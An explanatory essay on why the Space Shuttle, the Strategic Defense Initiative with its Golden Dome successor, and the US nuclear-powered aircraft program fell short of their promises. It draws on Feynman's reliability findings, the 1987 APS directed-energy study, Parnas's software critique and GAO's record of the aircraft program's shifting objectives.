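Planners in 1971 thought workers could prepare a Shuttle for its next flight in as little as two weeks. They had some grounds for optimism. Ground crews had readied the X-15, an experimental rocket plane, in as little as six working days, and rocket engines of the 1960s had survived dozens of test firings. But the X-15 never had to withstand a return from orbit, and the Shuttle's main engines ran at more than three times the pressure of the Apollo engines.

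The engines wore out much faster than planned. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that they were supposed to last for 55 missions, but technicians had to replace the high-pressure fuel pump after every three or four missions' worth of running and the oxygen pump after every five or six. Feynman blamed much of the difficulty on how NASA developed the engine. Engineers usually test the materials first, then the parts, then the whole engine. NASA put the Shuttle's engine together all at once, so faults were hard to trace, and correcting one could mean redesigning the engine.

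The heat shield also added work between flights. OMB's spending limit favored an aluminum orbiter, which was cheaper to build than a titanium one but needed protection over more of its surface, because aluminum could withstand only about 300 °F and titanium could withstand 650 °F. Heppenheimer notes that a titanium orbiter would have cost less to refurbish between missions. NASA protected the aluminum mainly with silica tiles, which were still laboratory items when Lockheed proposed them in 1969. Technicians had to inspect the tiles after every flight. By the end, the program needed 35,000 people to service and maintain the vehicles, according to Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011). In 1972 NASA had assumed that launching a Shuttle would take fewer workers than launching the smaller, unmanned Titan IIIC.

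Even with faster repairs, crew training and a shortage of spare parts would have limited the flight rate. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, on which Feynman served, found that NASA's two flight simulators could train crews for no more than 12 to 15 flights a year. NASA had also put off buying spare parts to save money. By early 1986 it had received only 32,000 of the 50,000 it needed, so technicians took parts from one orbiter to get another ready, including 45 of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger required before its last flight.

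### Pressure to fly more often

On July 4, 1982, the day the fourth test flight ended, President Reagan made the Shuttle the country's main launcher for civilian and military missions. He also made it a priority to get the Shuttle "fully operational". The next year NASA's administrator, James Beggs, said it already was. The commission thought that calling the Shuttle operational had encouraged managers to forget they were still flying an experimental vehicle.

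By 1985, NASA had lowered its target from about one flight a week to 24 a year, which it planned to reach by 1990. The nine flights of 1985 had already strained the system, the commission found, but NASA scheduled fifteen for 1986. Some employees at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen on January 6, 1986, less than five minutes before a planned liftoff.

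The schedule also left less time to learn from each flight. NASA held the main readiness review for Challenger while the previous mission was still in orbit. Inspectors found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, one of the rubber seals in the joints of that mission's boosters, but they found it too late for the formal review. On January 28 a booster seal failed and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

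The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pushed for a launch that day. The pressure it described came from years of trying to meet the flight rate. A slower schedule might not have saved Challenger, because managers already knew that O-rings had eroded on earlier flights and had accepted it. In one case a ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that the design had failed.

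Feynman also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched every day for 300 years and expected to lose one vehicle. He compared that figure with the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought careful work might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. NASA's planners had been less confident than the managers in 1972, when they allowed for one lost orbiter in the first 1,000 flights.

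NASA lost two orbiters in 135 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 39 percent. Feynman could not tell whether managers had exaggerated the shuttle's reliability for outsiders or for themselves. Either way, a lower estimate of the risk made it easier to justify a fast schedule.

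The second loss came in 2003, when Columbia broke up after foam from the external tank damaged its wing. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, describes "production pressures" that had persisted since Challenger. As with the O-rings, managers had come to treat foam strikes as normal because earlier flights had survived them.

### Whether the aim or the design was wrong

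The Shuttle did work that no other vehicle of its time could do. Astronauts used it to repair and upgrade the Hubble Space Telescope and to assemble much of the International Space Station. In November 1984 they brought two stranded communications satellites back to Earth. These achievements support NASA's claim that the Shuttle had value beyond saving money, but they do little to strengthen the economic case, which needed repairs to be routine and cheap. The commission considered the 1984 rescue a resounding success but warned that NASA could not keep taking on such special missions while running a regular freight service, because both drew on the same staff and equipment.

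Budget cuts led NASA to choose a design that was cheaper to develop but more expensive to fly. The cuts don't excuse NASA's forecast, though, because it promised 581 flights and a cost of $160 a pound in March 1972, after it had accepted that design. It is also unclear whether the original design would have done better, since its booster alone would have needed twelve of the main engines that later proved hard to maintain.

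Later rockets suggest that reuse was a reasonable aim. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in 2015, and the rocket now launches more than a hundred times a year, mostly with boosters that have flown before. SpaceX chose an easier problem than NASA did. A Falcon 9 booster carries no crew and separates well short of orbital speed, so it needs nothing like the Shuttle's heat shield, and SpaceX still throws away the upper stage. SpaceX also creates most of its own demand, by launching satellites for its internet service, Starlink. NASA had counted on other agencies and companies to fill the Shuttle's flights, and few of them had committed to doing so.

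## A political goal set before the technical case: the Strategic Defense Initiative

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in a televised speech on military spending on March 23, 1983. He had no design or cost estimate for it, whereas NASA had to justify the Shuttle with figures that auditors could check. He hoped a missile shield would end Americans' dependence on the threat of retaliation to deter a Soviet attack.

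Hardly any scientists had reviewed the idea before the speech. Frances FitzGerald's history *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000) describes how a few members of the National Security Council staff drafted the passage in secret. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Reagan in February that missile defense deserved more attention, but had not proposed a program like this one. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, learned of it only days before the speech. James Fletcher, who had headed NASA when it forecast 581 Shuttle flights, led the main technical review afterwards. Reagan had asked for a research plan to reach the goal, so Fletcher's panel was poorly placed to conclude that it was unreachable.

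### What a missile defense has to do

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. During the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the rocket is burning and still carries all its warheads. Its exhaust is easy to see from space, but it is much brighter than the missile, so a defender has to work out where in the plume to aim. In the post-boost phase, a small vehicle called a bus releases the warheads one after another, along with decoys.

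The warheads and decoys then coast through space for most of the flight, a phase called midcourse. The defender has more time but must tell warheads from decoys, and because there is no air, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. In the terminal phase, the atmosphere slows the decoys and exposes the warheads, but only about a minute before they explode.

Planners hoped that several imperfect layers of defense would add up to a good one. If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 nuclear warheads and three independent layers each stopped 80 percent of what reached them, 80 warheads would get through (10,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). That is under 1 percent of the attack, but it could still destroy most of the largest American cities.

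However, the layers would not be independent, because each would have to deal with whatever the previous one missed. *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, a 1987 American Physical Society (APS) study by Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues, estimated that the Soviet Union could put half a million or more warheads and decoys into space. Stopping 80 percent of them in the boost phase would still leave at least 100,000. The study warned that if the later layers became overloaded, the whole defense would fail catastrophically rather than gradually.

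Suppose the 10,000 warheads are spread evenly among 500,000 objects. The midcourse layer can sort through 100,000 objects, and the terminal layer has enough interceptors to engage 400 warheads. Each layer stops 80 percent of the warheads within its capacity.

| Case | Warheads left after boost phase | After midcourse | Reaching targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost layer stops 80% | 2,000 | 400 | 80 |
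| Boost layer stops 60%, later layers have unlimited capacity | 4,000 | 800 | 160 |
| Boost layer stops 60%, later layers are overloaded | 4,000 | 2,400 | 2,080 |

A moderately worse boost layer would let through 26 times as many warheads. A fault that the layers share, such as the loss of the satellites that track the missiles, could weaken the defense even more. Suppose such a fault disabled all three layers in one attack out of ten, and each layer stopped 89 percent of the warheads that reached it in the other nine. Each layer would still stop 80 percent on average, but an average of about 1,000 warheads would get through instead of 80.

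### The physicists' study

Supporters of SDI expected directed-energy weapons, which use lasers or particle beams, to be crucial. Physicists disagreed about these weapons so strongly that the American Physical Society (APS) appointed a panel to study them. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and C. K. N. Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories led the panel. Several members worked for the Air Force, the Army's military academy or the Sandia weapons laboratory, so the panel was not made up of outsiders hostile to the military.

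Private donors paid for the 18-month study, and SDI's managers gave the panel classified briefings. Government security reviewers then removed some details of how an attacker could defeat the defense, so the published version may have made the task look easier than the panel thought.

The panel found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense.

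| Weapon | Achieved by 1987 | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser | Over 200 kilowatts with an acceptable beam | At least 100 times the power |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times the power |
| Excimer laser | 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 10,000 times the energy |
| Free-electron laser | Peak of about 1 megawatt at the right wavelength | 100,000 to 1 million times the peak power |
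| Neutral particle beam | Enough energy or enough current, but not both | About 100 times |

Bloembergen and colleagues thought there was too little information to decide whether the weapons were possible, and that researchers would need a decade or more just to provide it. They pointed out that satellites are easier targets than missiles, because satellites follow known orbits and carry delicate mirrors and sensors. A laser too weak to stop missiles could still destroy the satellites that the defense depended on. Better lasers would therefore help the attacker as well, and the Soviet Union would have years to prepare while the United States built its defense.

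### The rebuttals and what followed

SDI's managers called these conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". In the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), they replied that research had advanced while the panel was writing. They had built an ion source with 50 percent more current than a particle-beam weapon would need. They described the remaining work as a "modest extrapolation" from 5 million electron volts to higher energies, although the panel thought a weapon would need a few hundred million.

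The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, criticized the study on different grounds. In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, Holmes (1987) objected that the panel had left out kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it, and argued that the government could deploy them in the 1990s. The panel did leave them out, but it had said that it was studying only directed energy. A month later, in *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (1987), Holmes called on the APS to withdraw the study.

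That demand relied on claims by two physicists from the national weapons laboratories, Lowell Wood and Gregory Canavan, who told House Republicans in May 1987 that the panel had made errors of up to a hundredfold, all of them too pessimistic. At least one of their criticisms seems justified. The panel thought a particle-beam weapon would need a billion watts of electricity, but its own figures for the beam, a tenth of an ampere at a few hundred million volts, imply only about a hundred million watts at the efficiency Wood and Canavan assumed.

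Wood and Canavan's argument about chemical lasers was weaker. They said SDI had already tested a laser at several million watts, many times the panel's figure of 200 kilowatts. But the panel counted only power delivered with an acceptable beam, and Wood and Canavan conceded that no single laser had yet combined the necessary power, efficiency and beam quality.

Wood and Canavan thought the chances of building an effective defense within the next decade, at moderate cost, were "quite reasonable." Nobody built one in that time, and the government did not field kinetic weapons against long-range missiles in the 1990s either. The first interceptors of the current ground-based system went into their silos only in 2004. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency came closest with directed energy in 2010, when its iodine laser aboard a Boeing 747 destroyed a short-range missile in its boost phase. Defense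 Secretary Robert Gates had already told Congress that a useful version would need 20 to 30 times the power, and the Pentagon later canceled the project.

The Soviet collapse and budget cuts make this an imperfect test of the technical forecasts, but the panel's refusal to promise a result has held up much better than the dates its critics gave. The panel's own timetable was also uncertain. Panel member Petras Avizonis of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory told *The Albuquerque Tribune* that "10 years or whatever" was a huge overgeneralization. He thought the work might take longer or much less time, and stressed that no basic law of physics ruled it out.

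### Optimism that nobody corrected: the X-ray laser

The most ambitious directed-energy weapon was the X-ray laser. A nuclear bomb would make thin rods emit powerful beams of X-rays in the instant before the explosion destroyed them. Scientists at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, tested the idea underground. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and establish the laboratory, promoted the laser directly to senior officials.

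William Broad's *Teller's War* (1992), a journalist's history of the episode, describes the letters. In December 1983 Teller told Keyworth that the X-ray laser was entering its engineering phase, which implied that scientists had settled the basic physics. A year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, and suggested that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the whole Soviet force of land-based missiles.

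Roy Woodruff, Livermore's head of weapons research, thought both claims were seriously misleading and drafted letters to correct them. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send them. Woodruff resigned from that post in October 1985. By then scientists at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, had questioned the test results. They suspected that mirrors in the measuring instruments had glowed under the bomb's radiation, which would have made the laser look brighter than it was.

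In 1987 the APS panel accepted that researchers had demonstrated an X-ray laser, but found no proof that anyone could make a militarily useful one. Wood, whose Livermore group had worked on the device, nevertheless told House Republicans a month later that a single X-ray laser might destroy every missile bus over an area the size of a continent. The United States never built such a weapon.

Teller may have believed everything he wrote, and the word "potentially" made his boldest claim hard to call false. The process failed because officials read Teller's letters without reading Woodruff's objections. Secrecy made this failure more likely, because most physicists who might have challenged the claims could not see the test data.

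### Software that nobody could test

Even if the weapons worked, computers would have to track the missiles, choose targets and assign weapons to them within minutes. The computer scientist David Parnas joined an SDI advisory panel on this problem and resigned in June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software.

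The argument starts with why software is harder to test than most other engineered products. A bridge that is slightly weaker than planned will usually carry slightly less weight, so engineers can test it at a few loads and estimate the rest. But a single wrong character can make a whole program fail, and a large program can be in far too many states for anyone to test them all. Programmers therefore make large systems reliable by using them and correcting the faults they find.

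SDI's programmers would not know in advance what Soviet missiles and decoys would look like or which of their own computers an attack would destroy. They could not rehearse a full nuclear attack, and a real one would be over before they could correct any errors. Simulations would help only with problems their designers had thought of. Engineers face a similar difficulty with AI systems they cannot test in the situation that matters.

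The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport group, replied that the software was feasible if designers built many battle stations that could work largely on their own, rather than one tightly coordinated system. Engineers could test each station separately, and if one failed, the others could continue. This design would have reduced the problem, but the stations would still have needed to share tracking data, and testing them one at a time would not have shown how they behaved together under attack.

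Other defenders of SDI pointed to the telephone network, which was huge and very reliable. But telephone engineers could correct faults during everyday use, and they did not face an enemy trying to overload the network at its weakest point. In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment agreed with Parnas on the main point. It saw a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war.

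Parnas's argument does not prove that the software would have failed. A defense that might work could still discourage an attacker, who could not be sure it would fail. But Reagan had hoped to stop relying on the threat of retaliation, and the United States could do that only if it was confident that the shield would work.

### How the goal shrank

By 1987 the Pentagon was planning a first phase that would stop only part of a Soviet attack, reportedly about 30 percent of the warheads in the first wave. This phase was meant to strengthen deterrence rather than replace it, by making Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. In 1991 the goal became stopping limited strikes of up to about 200 warheads, such as a rogue commander or a smaller country might launch.

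In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin renamed the program the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. It would give priority to theater defense, which protects troops and allies from shorter-range missiles like those Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The government had spent about $30 billion on the program by then.

The 1991 and 1993 changes partly reflected the end of the Cold War, after which it made little sense to keep preparing for a massive Soviet attack. The 1987 change is better evidence about the original promise, because the Soviet threat remained and planners were resetting the program's goals to match what they thought they could build.

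### Whether SDI put pressure on the Soviet Union

Some supporters argue that SDI succeeded anyway, by threatening the Soviet Union with an arms race it could not afford. Soviet leaders did take the program seriously. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the talks ended without an agreement.

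SDI may have added to the pressure on Soviet leaders, but the evidence that it bankrupted them or forced them to negotiate is weak. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed that treaty in December. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, examined Soviet documents for *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) and found that Soviet experts soon concluded they could counter a shield more cheaply than the United States could build one. The Soviet defense industry also used SDI to win support for projects it already wanted.

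A program meant to frighten an opponent also gives officials a reason to exaggerate what it can do. GAO reported in 1994 that the Army had planned to fake a hit in early interceptor tests by blowing up the target if the interceptor passed close to it. The Army dropped the plan before its first successful interception, in June 1984. But for that test it heated the target and turned it sideways, which made the target easier for the interceptor to find.

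### Golden Dome

President Trump revived the idea of a national shield in January 2025, when he ordered a defense against missile attacks by any country, including Russia and China. That May, he said the system, now called Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

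The plan is already slower and, at least at first, smaller. General Michael Guetlein, who leads the program, said in September 2026 that the first stage would defend against a surprise attack on national leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that this stage will mainly connect existing equipment. A second stage, due by 2035, will depend on "next-generation technologies", including directed energy. The Pentagon now aims for an initial capability by the summer of 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). If officials count that as meeting the three-year promise, they will be accepting a limited shield in place of the complete one that was promised.

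Outside estimates of the cost are far higher than the official ones.

| Estimate | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | Complete system in three years |
| General Guetlein, March 2026 | $185 billion | Ten years |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | 20 years of a system broadly matching the president's order |
| American Enterprise Institute | $3.6 trillion | 20 years |

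The last figure comes from *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes costs for Congress, attributes about 60 percent of its total to interceptors in space. These would have to orbit low enough to reach a missile during the few minutes its engines burn, and at that height most of them would be too far away to intercept it at any given moment. CBO therefore assumed 7,800 satellites to engage just ten missiles launched at almost the same time. At $22 million each, the first set would cost about $172 billion, nearly all of Trump's original price. Atmospheric drag would limit each satellite's life to about five years, so the country would have to buy the set four times in 20 years.

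Guetlein has said that outside groups "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). CBO did not price the Pentagon's actual design, but the Pentagon had refused its requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association. The two estimates also cover different periods, which exaggerates the gap between them. CBO's figure is $60 billion a year and Guetlein's is $18.5 billion, about a threefold difference. Even the more expensive system that CBO priced would probably not stop an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026).

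By November 2026 Congress had provided about $24 billion, and the program's deputy director said all of it was committed. Money for 2027 was uncertain. The Pentagon had requested $17.1 billion through a special budget bill and only $398 million through the ordinary process. The Senate majority leader had indicated that the special bill was unlikely. Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget instead and asked for an independent cost estimate.

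Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the space-based interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027. The Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that passes the next stage, so at least part of the money depends on results. The first large tests of the wider Golden Dome system checked command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The deputy director said the command system had "passed with flying colors", but the program has released few details. Parnas's objection still applies, because such tests cannot reproduce a real attack.

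The narrower goal may still be too ambitious for 2028. Lamb and Grego (2026) estimate in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that a limited strike by Russia or China could involve a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads. They do not expect the existing ground-based system, even with planned improvements, to defend reliably against more than a few missiles with simple countermeasures in the next 15 years. They add that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over seven decades without showing that it can intercept even one warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

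## Objectives that kept changing: the nuclear-powered aircraft

The sponsors of the US nuclear-powered aircraft switched several times between building a bomber, flying a test airplane and doing research with no flight planned. SDI's goal shrank over ten years, but that program always aimed to defend against missiles.

The Air Force wanted a nuclear-powered airplane for its range, hoping it could bomb any target in the world from bases deep inside the United States. A few pounds of uranium could fly a supersonic airplane around the world many times, according to *Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion* (1957), a talk by engineers at NACA, the government agency that later became NASA. Exhaustion would force the crew to land long before the fuel ran out.

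### Heat and weight

An ordinary jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas out through a turbine and a nozzle. In a nuclear jet, a reactor heats the air instead. General Electric worked on the direct cycle, in which the air flows through the reactor itself. Pratt & Whitney worked on the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carries heat from the reactor to radiators inside the engine. Liquid metal removes heat better than air does, so the reactor and its shield can be smaller, but it is corrosive, which limits how hot the system can run.

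Both designs needed very hot reactors. Engineers can keep the walls of an ordinary engine cooler than the burning gas inside, but a reactor's solid fuel elements have to be hotter than the air they heat. Temperature greatly affected performance. General Electric expected one version of its engine to produce 26,000 pounds of thrust with air entering the turbine at 1,500 °F, and a later version to produce 42,000 pounds at 1,700 °F.

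The crew also needed protection from radiation. Dense materials such as lead stop gamma rays, and hydrogen-rich materials such as water or paraffin stop neutrons. A wall between the reactor and the cockpit would not have been enough, because the airframe, the air and the ground scatter radiation back toward the crew. Designers could save weight by splitting the shield between the reactor and the crew compartment. But more radiation would then reach the rest of the airplane, where it could damage materials and make some parts radioactive and therefore hard for mechanics to work on.

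NACA explained the problem with a weight budget. Structure and payload made up half the weight of a large conventional airplane, and engines and fuel the other half. Uranium weighs almost nothing by comparison, so a reactor and shield could weigh as much as the fuel they replaced. If they weighed more, the airplane would have to fly more slowly, and if they weighed much more, it could not fly at all.

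If the engines take up 15 percent of the airplane's weight, 35 percent is left for the reactor and shield. If those weigh 50 tons, the whole airplane must weigh about 143 tons. A cooler reactor requires bigger engines. If the engines take up 25 percent of the weight, only 25 percent is left for the same reactor and shield, and the airplane must weigh 200 tons. A heavier airplane also needs more thrust and therefore a more powerful reactor, which gives off more radiation and needs a heavier shield.

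### The 1948 forecast

In 1947 the Air Force insisted that it could demonstrate nuclear flight within five years. J. Robert Oppenheimer and other physicists thought this schedule bordered on lunacy, according to *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site where General Electric later tested its reactors. They wanted to develop better materials before planning flights.

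The Lexington Project reviewers, who called nuclear flight a strong probability in 1948, were much less optimistic about the date. Idaho National Laboratory reports that they expected it to take at least 15 years and $1 billion to get an airplane flying, while a chronology in *Giving Wings To The Atom* puts their forecast at 15 to 20 years and $2 billion. The higher figures would have been about right. By 1961 the program had spent about $1 billion, and Kennedy expected a first flight, then planned for 1965, to cost about $1 billion more.

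The reviewers also warned that guided missiles might make a nuclear bomber obsolete within fifteen years, and that a crash would leave the site uninhabitable. The Air Force repeated the review's judgment that success was probable, while scientists and budget officials pointed to its warning about crashes.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for the reactors, asked the Pentagon in December 1948 whether a nuclear airplane was worth its high cost. It asked again two years later, when qualified staff were becoming scarce. The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered in March 1951, 27 months after the first request. They said there was a military requirement for an aircraft reactor, but gave it a lower priority than reactors that made material for bombs.

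### Eight objectives in nine years

GAO's history of the program divides the years after April 1952 into eight periods with different objectives and gives the dates by which planners expected the first nuclear-powered flight.

| Period | Objective | Expected first flight |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952–May 1953 | Test flight of a nuclear airplane | Late 1956 |
| May 1953–November 1954 | Research on reactors and components | None planned |
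| November 1954–December 1956 | Bomber capable of supersonic flight | Second half of 1960 |
| January–March 1957 | Experimental engine | None planned |
| April 1957–February 1958 | Experimental engine, then flight | Late 1963 or 1964 |
| March–October 1958 | Militarily useful subsonic airplane | No fixed date |
| October 1958–July 1959 | Bomber that stays in the air and launches missiles | No fixed date |
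| July 1959–March 1961 | Research on high-performance reactors | Mid-1965 |

Planners set the 1956 date for the first flight about four and a half years ahead. In July 1960, after eight years of work, they set the 1965 date about five years ahead, so the first flight was no closer.

The first reversal came in the spring of 1953. Air Force science advisers recommended halving the program because the technology and the rate of progress did not justify its size. The National Security Council, which advised the president, then decided the country did not need the program. General Electric had already made most of the major parts of a reactor for ground tests, but had to stop work on it. In December the Air Force told the AEC that an intercontinental bomber was a requirement of the highest priority, and that a nuclear one might be possible by 1960.

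In March 1955 the Air Force issued a formal requirement for the bomber, Weapon System 125-A. It was to cruise at about nine tenths of the speed of sound, fly faster than sound near the target if possible, and enter service in 1963. Three months later, another group of Air Force advisers warned that the bomber might be three to five years late. When engineers began designing the reactors in detail, they found the available materials could not deliver the required performance. The airplane would be too heavy and could not fly far enough at supersonic speed. The government canceled the bomber in December 1956.

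### What the changes cost

Government agencies spent about $17.1 million on buildings and equipment that they hardly used for their intended purpose, or never used at all. The AEC built a test facility with a hangar in Idaho for $8.1 million and used it only for incidental storage. The Air Force spent $6.3 million on a radiator-testing laboratory that remained an unfinished shell. It also spent about $400,000 in Georgia on two bridges and nearly six miles of road to a facility that was never built. The agencies also paid about $3 million for designs they never used.

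These items account for only about 2 percent of the program's cost, so they cannot explain why it failed. They also leave out work on canceled reactors. Pratt & Whitney and Oak Ridge National Laboratory spent about $48 million on a liquid-fuel reactor before the AEC canceled it in October 1957, because the agency could afford only one of the two indirect-cycle designs. Some of that spending produced useful knowledge, and the AEC might have dropped one of the designs even if the program's objective had been stable.

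Outside reviewers often had little time to learn about the program. GAO counted at least 14 reviews from 1955 to 1960, mostly by temporary groups. It could compare the membership of five groups, and only one of their 28 members had served on more than one of them. The group that reviewed the whole program in April 1957 spent one day with each of the four main contractors and five days in Washington. A later group asked the Air Force to protect contractors from the "harassment" of constant reviews and to appoint a permanent board. The Pentagon told GAO that it had set up a permanent group at least a year before the program ended, and that this group's reports played an important part in the decision to cancel.

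Other delays had little to do with the changing objectives. General Electric would not handle enough nuclear material for important reactor experiments until the government agreed to cover its full liability for a nuclear accident. The two sides took three years to agree on the terms, which delayed the experiments by about 18 months. For most of the 1950s, one Air Force general, Donald Keirn, ran the work for both the Air Force and the AEC (Waid 2021, *Manned Nuclear Aircraft Propulsion*). That made coordination easier, but Keirn could not settle whether the country wanted the airplane.

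### What the reactors achieved

In November 1954, engineers at Oak Ridge ran a small reactor hot enough for a jet engine, in an experiment that cost about $4 million. No one was known to have drawn power from a reactor at such temperatures before. In January 1956, General Electric ran a jet engine in Idaho on reactor heat alone, after starting it with chemical fuel. The company tested improved fuel elements and other reactor parts in 1957. Between November 1960 and January 1961, it started two jet engines and brought them to normal operating speed using only nuclear heat, with the reactor lying horizontally as it would in an airplane.

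The Air Force also flew a modified B-36 bomber 47 times to test shielding. Some flights carried a working reactor, but it did not power the airplane. The program's tests showed that a reactor could run a jet engine and that an airplane could carry a reactor, but not that one reactor could be both light enough to carry and powerful enough to keep a useful airplane in the air.

Engineers did learn a lot about shielding and heat-resistant materials. The AEC said this knowledge was very valuable to the space program, but that nobody could calculate how much time or money it had saved. The AEC had paid for nearly half the work, so it had an interest in assessing the results generously.

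### Why the work continued

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the program's most persistent political supporter. In October 1957, shortly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the committee's research subcommittee appealed directly to President Eisenhower to support the program. Eisenhower refused to speed up the first flight because he thought a demonstration would divert effort from building a useful military airplane. In February 1959 the committee complained that the government was spending $150 million a year on a "holding operation" to avoid difficult decisions.

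The contractors also wanted the work to continue, and employed more than 7,000 people on it when it ended. The Air Force paid General Electric and Pratt & Whitney fees averaging about 7 percent of estimated costs, almost twice the AEC's rate.

Rivalry between the services produced more proposals. The Navy wanted a nuclear seaplane, and in December 1957 it suggested putting a nuclear propeller engine into the Princess, a British flying boat. The Air Force objected to sharing General Electric's staff with the Navy unless the Air Force's engine came first. The Pentagon never approved the Princess plan, and in December 1959 it told the Navy to end its separate engine work.

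Supporters also argued that the Soviet Union might get there first. On December 1, 1958, the trade magazine Aviation Week reported, with drawings, that a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber already existed. Hundreds of American newspapers picked up the story, according to *Fakes that pay off*, an article by the Canadian museum organization Ingenium. N.Z. Press Association's *Atom-Powered Bomber* reported that some defense officials thought there was some truth in it, but Time's *Slow Bird* described the Pentagon as skeptical.

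The Soviet nuclear-powered bomber did not exist. Garthoff (2016), writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, compared the magazine's story with secret American assessments from 1957 to 1963. Analysts suspected that the Soviet Union had a program, but never found evidence of a nuclear-powered airplane. Air Force intelligence repeatedly predicted faster Soviet progress than the joint assessments did. Garthoff concludes that most of the story was invented to win support for the American program. The assessments are good evidence that the story was false, but weaker evidence of the motive behind it. The drawings roughly resembled the M-50, a real Soviet bomber with ordinary engines, so part of the story may have begun as an honest mistake.

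The Soviet Union had a smaller project. Soviet intelligence learned of an American B-36 shielding flight in December 1955 and took it as a step toward a nuclear bomber, which encouraged Soviet scientists. In the summer of 1961 they flew a reactor aboard a modified bomber, again without using it for propulsion, and soon found the shielding problem too great.

The false report kept attention on the American program but did not lead to a test flight. In July 1959 Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, rejected plans for an early flight and told the agencies to concentrate on better reactors.

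### Missiles and the end of the program

The Air Force started work on both ballistic missiles and nuclear aircraft in 1946. By the late 1950s, missiles could deliver bombs across continents, the nuclear airplane's main job, without a crew to shield. Conventional airplanes had also improved, and a Pentagon study group concluded that nuclear ones would not be substantially better.

In June 1959 the Joint Chiefs said they still saw considerable military potential in a nuclear airplane, but could no longer state a requirement for one or say which weapon system would use it. York expected no useful version before about 1970. In July the AEC's chairman, John McCone, complained that his agency had spent years on a reactor and then learned that it did not meet the Pentagon's needs. He asked for firm requirements so that this would not happen with the next reactor.

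In his last budget, in January 1961, Eisenhower cut the program in half and kept only one of the two engines, without saying which. On March 28 Kennedy asked Congress to end work on both. He kept some research on reactors and heat-resistant materials and moved it to the AEC's budget, where he thought it belonged. Two days later the agencies began telling contractors to stop.

### Whether steadier objectives would have saved it

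The Pentagon agreed with GAO that slow decisions and changing goals had harmed the program. McCone wrote in 1959 that the changes had repeatedly delayed a first flight. His scientific advisers had just concluded that General Electric's direct-cycle engine could power an experimental airplane. If they were right, a steadier program might have flown one before 1961.

But GAO did not examine whether the changes were justified. The Air Force told GAO that the goal had changed because officials kept comparing what engineers could build with what the military needed. The main cutbacks fit that explanation. Officials cut the program in 1953 after advisers questioned its progress, canceled the bomber in 1956 after its design fell short, and gave up the goal of early flight in 1959 when there was no longer a stated requirement. Political pressure helped bring flight goals back. In February 1957, two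 months after the bomber's cancellation, the Joint Committee's research subcommittee asked the Air Force for a definite objective, and by April the Air Force was again planning nuclear bombers, this time for 1966 to 1969.

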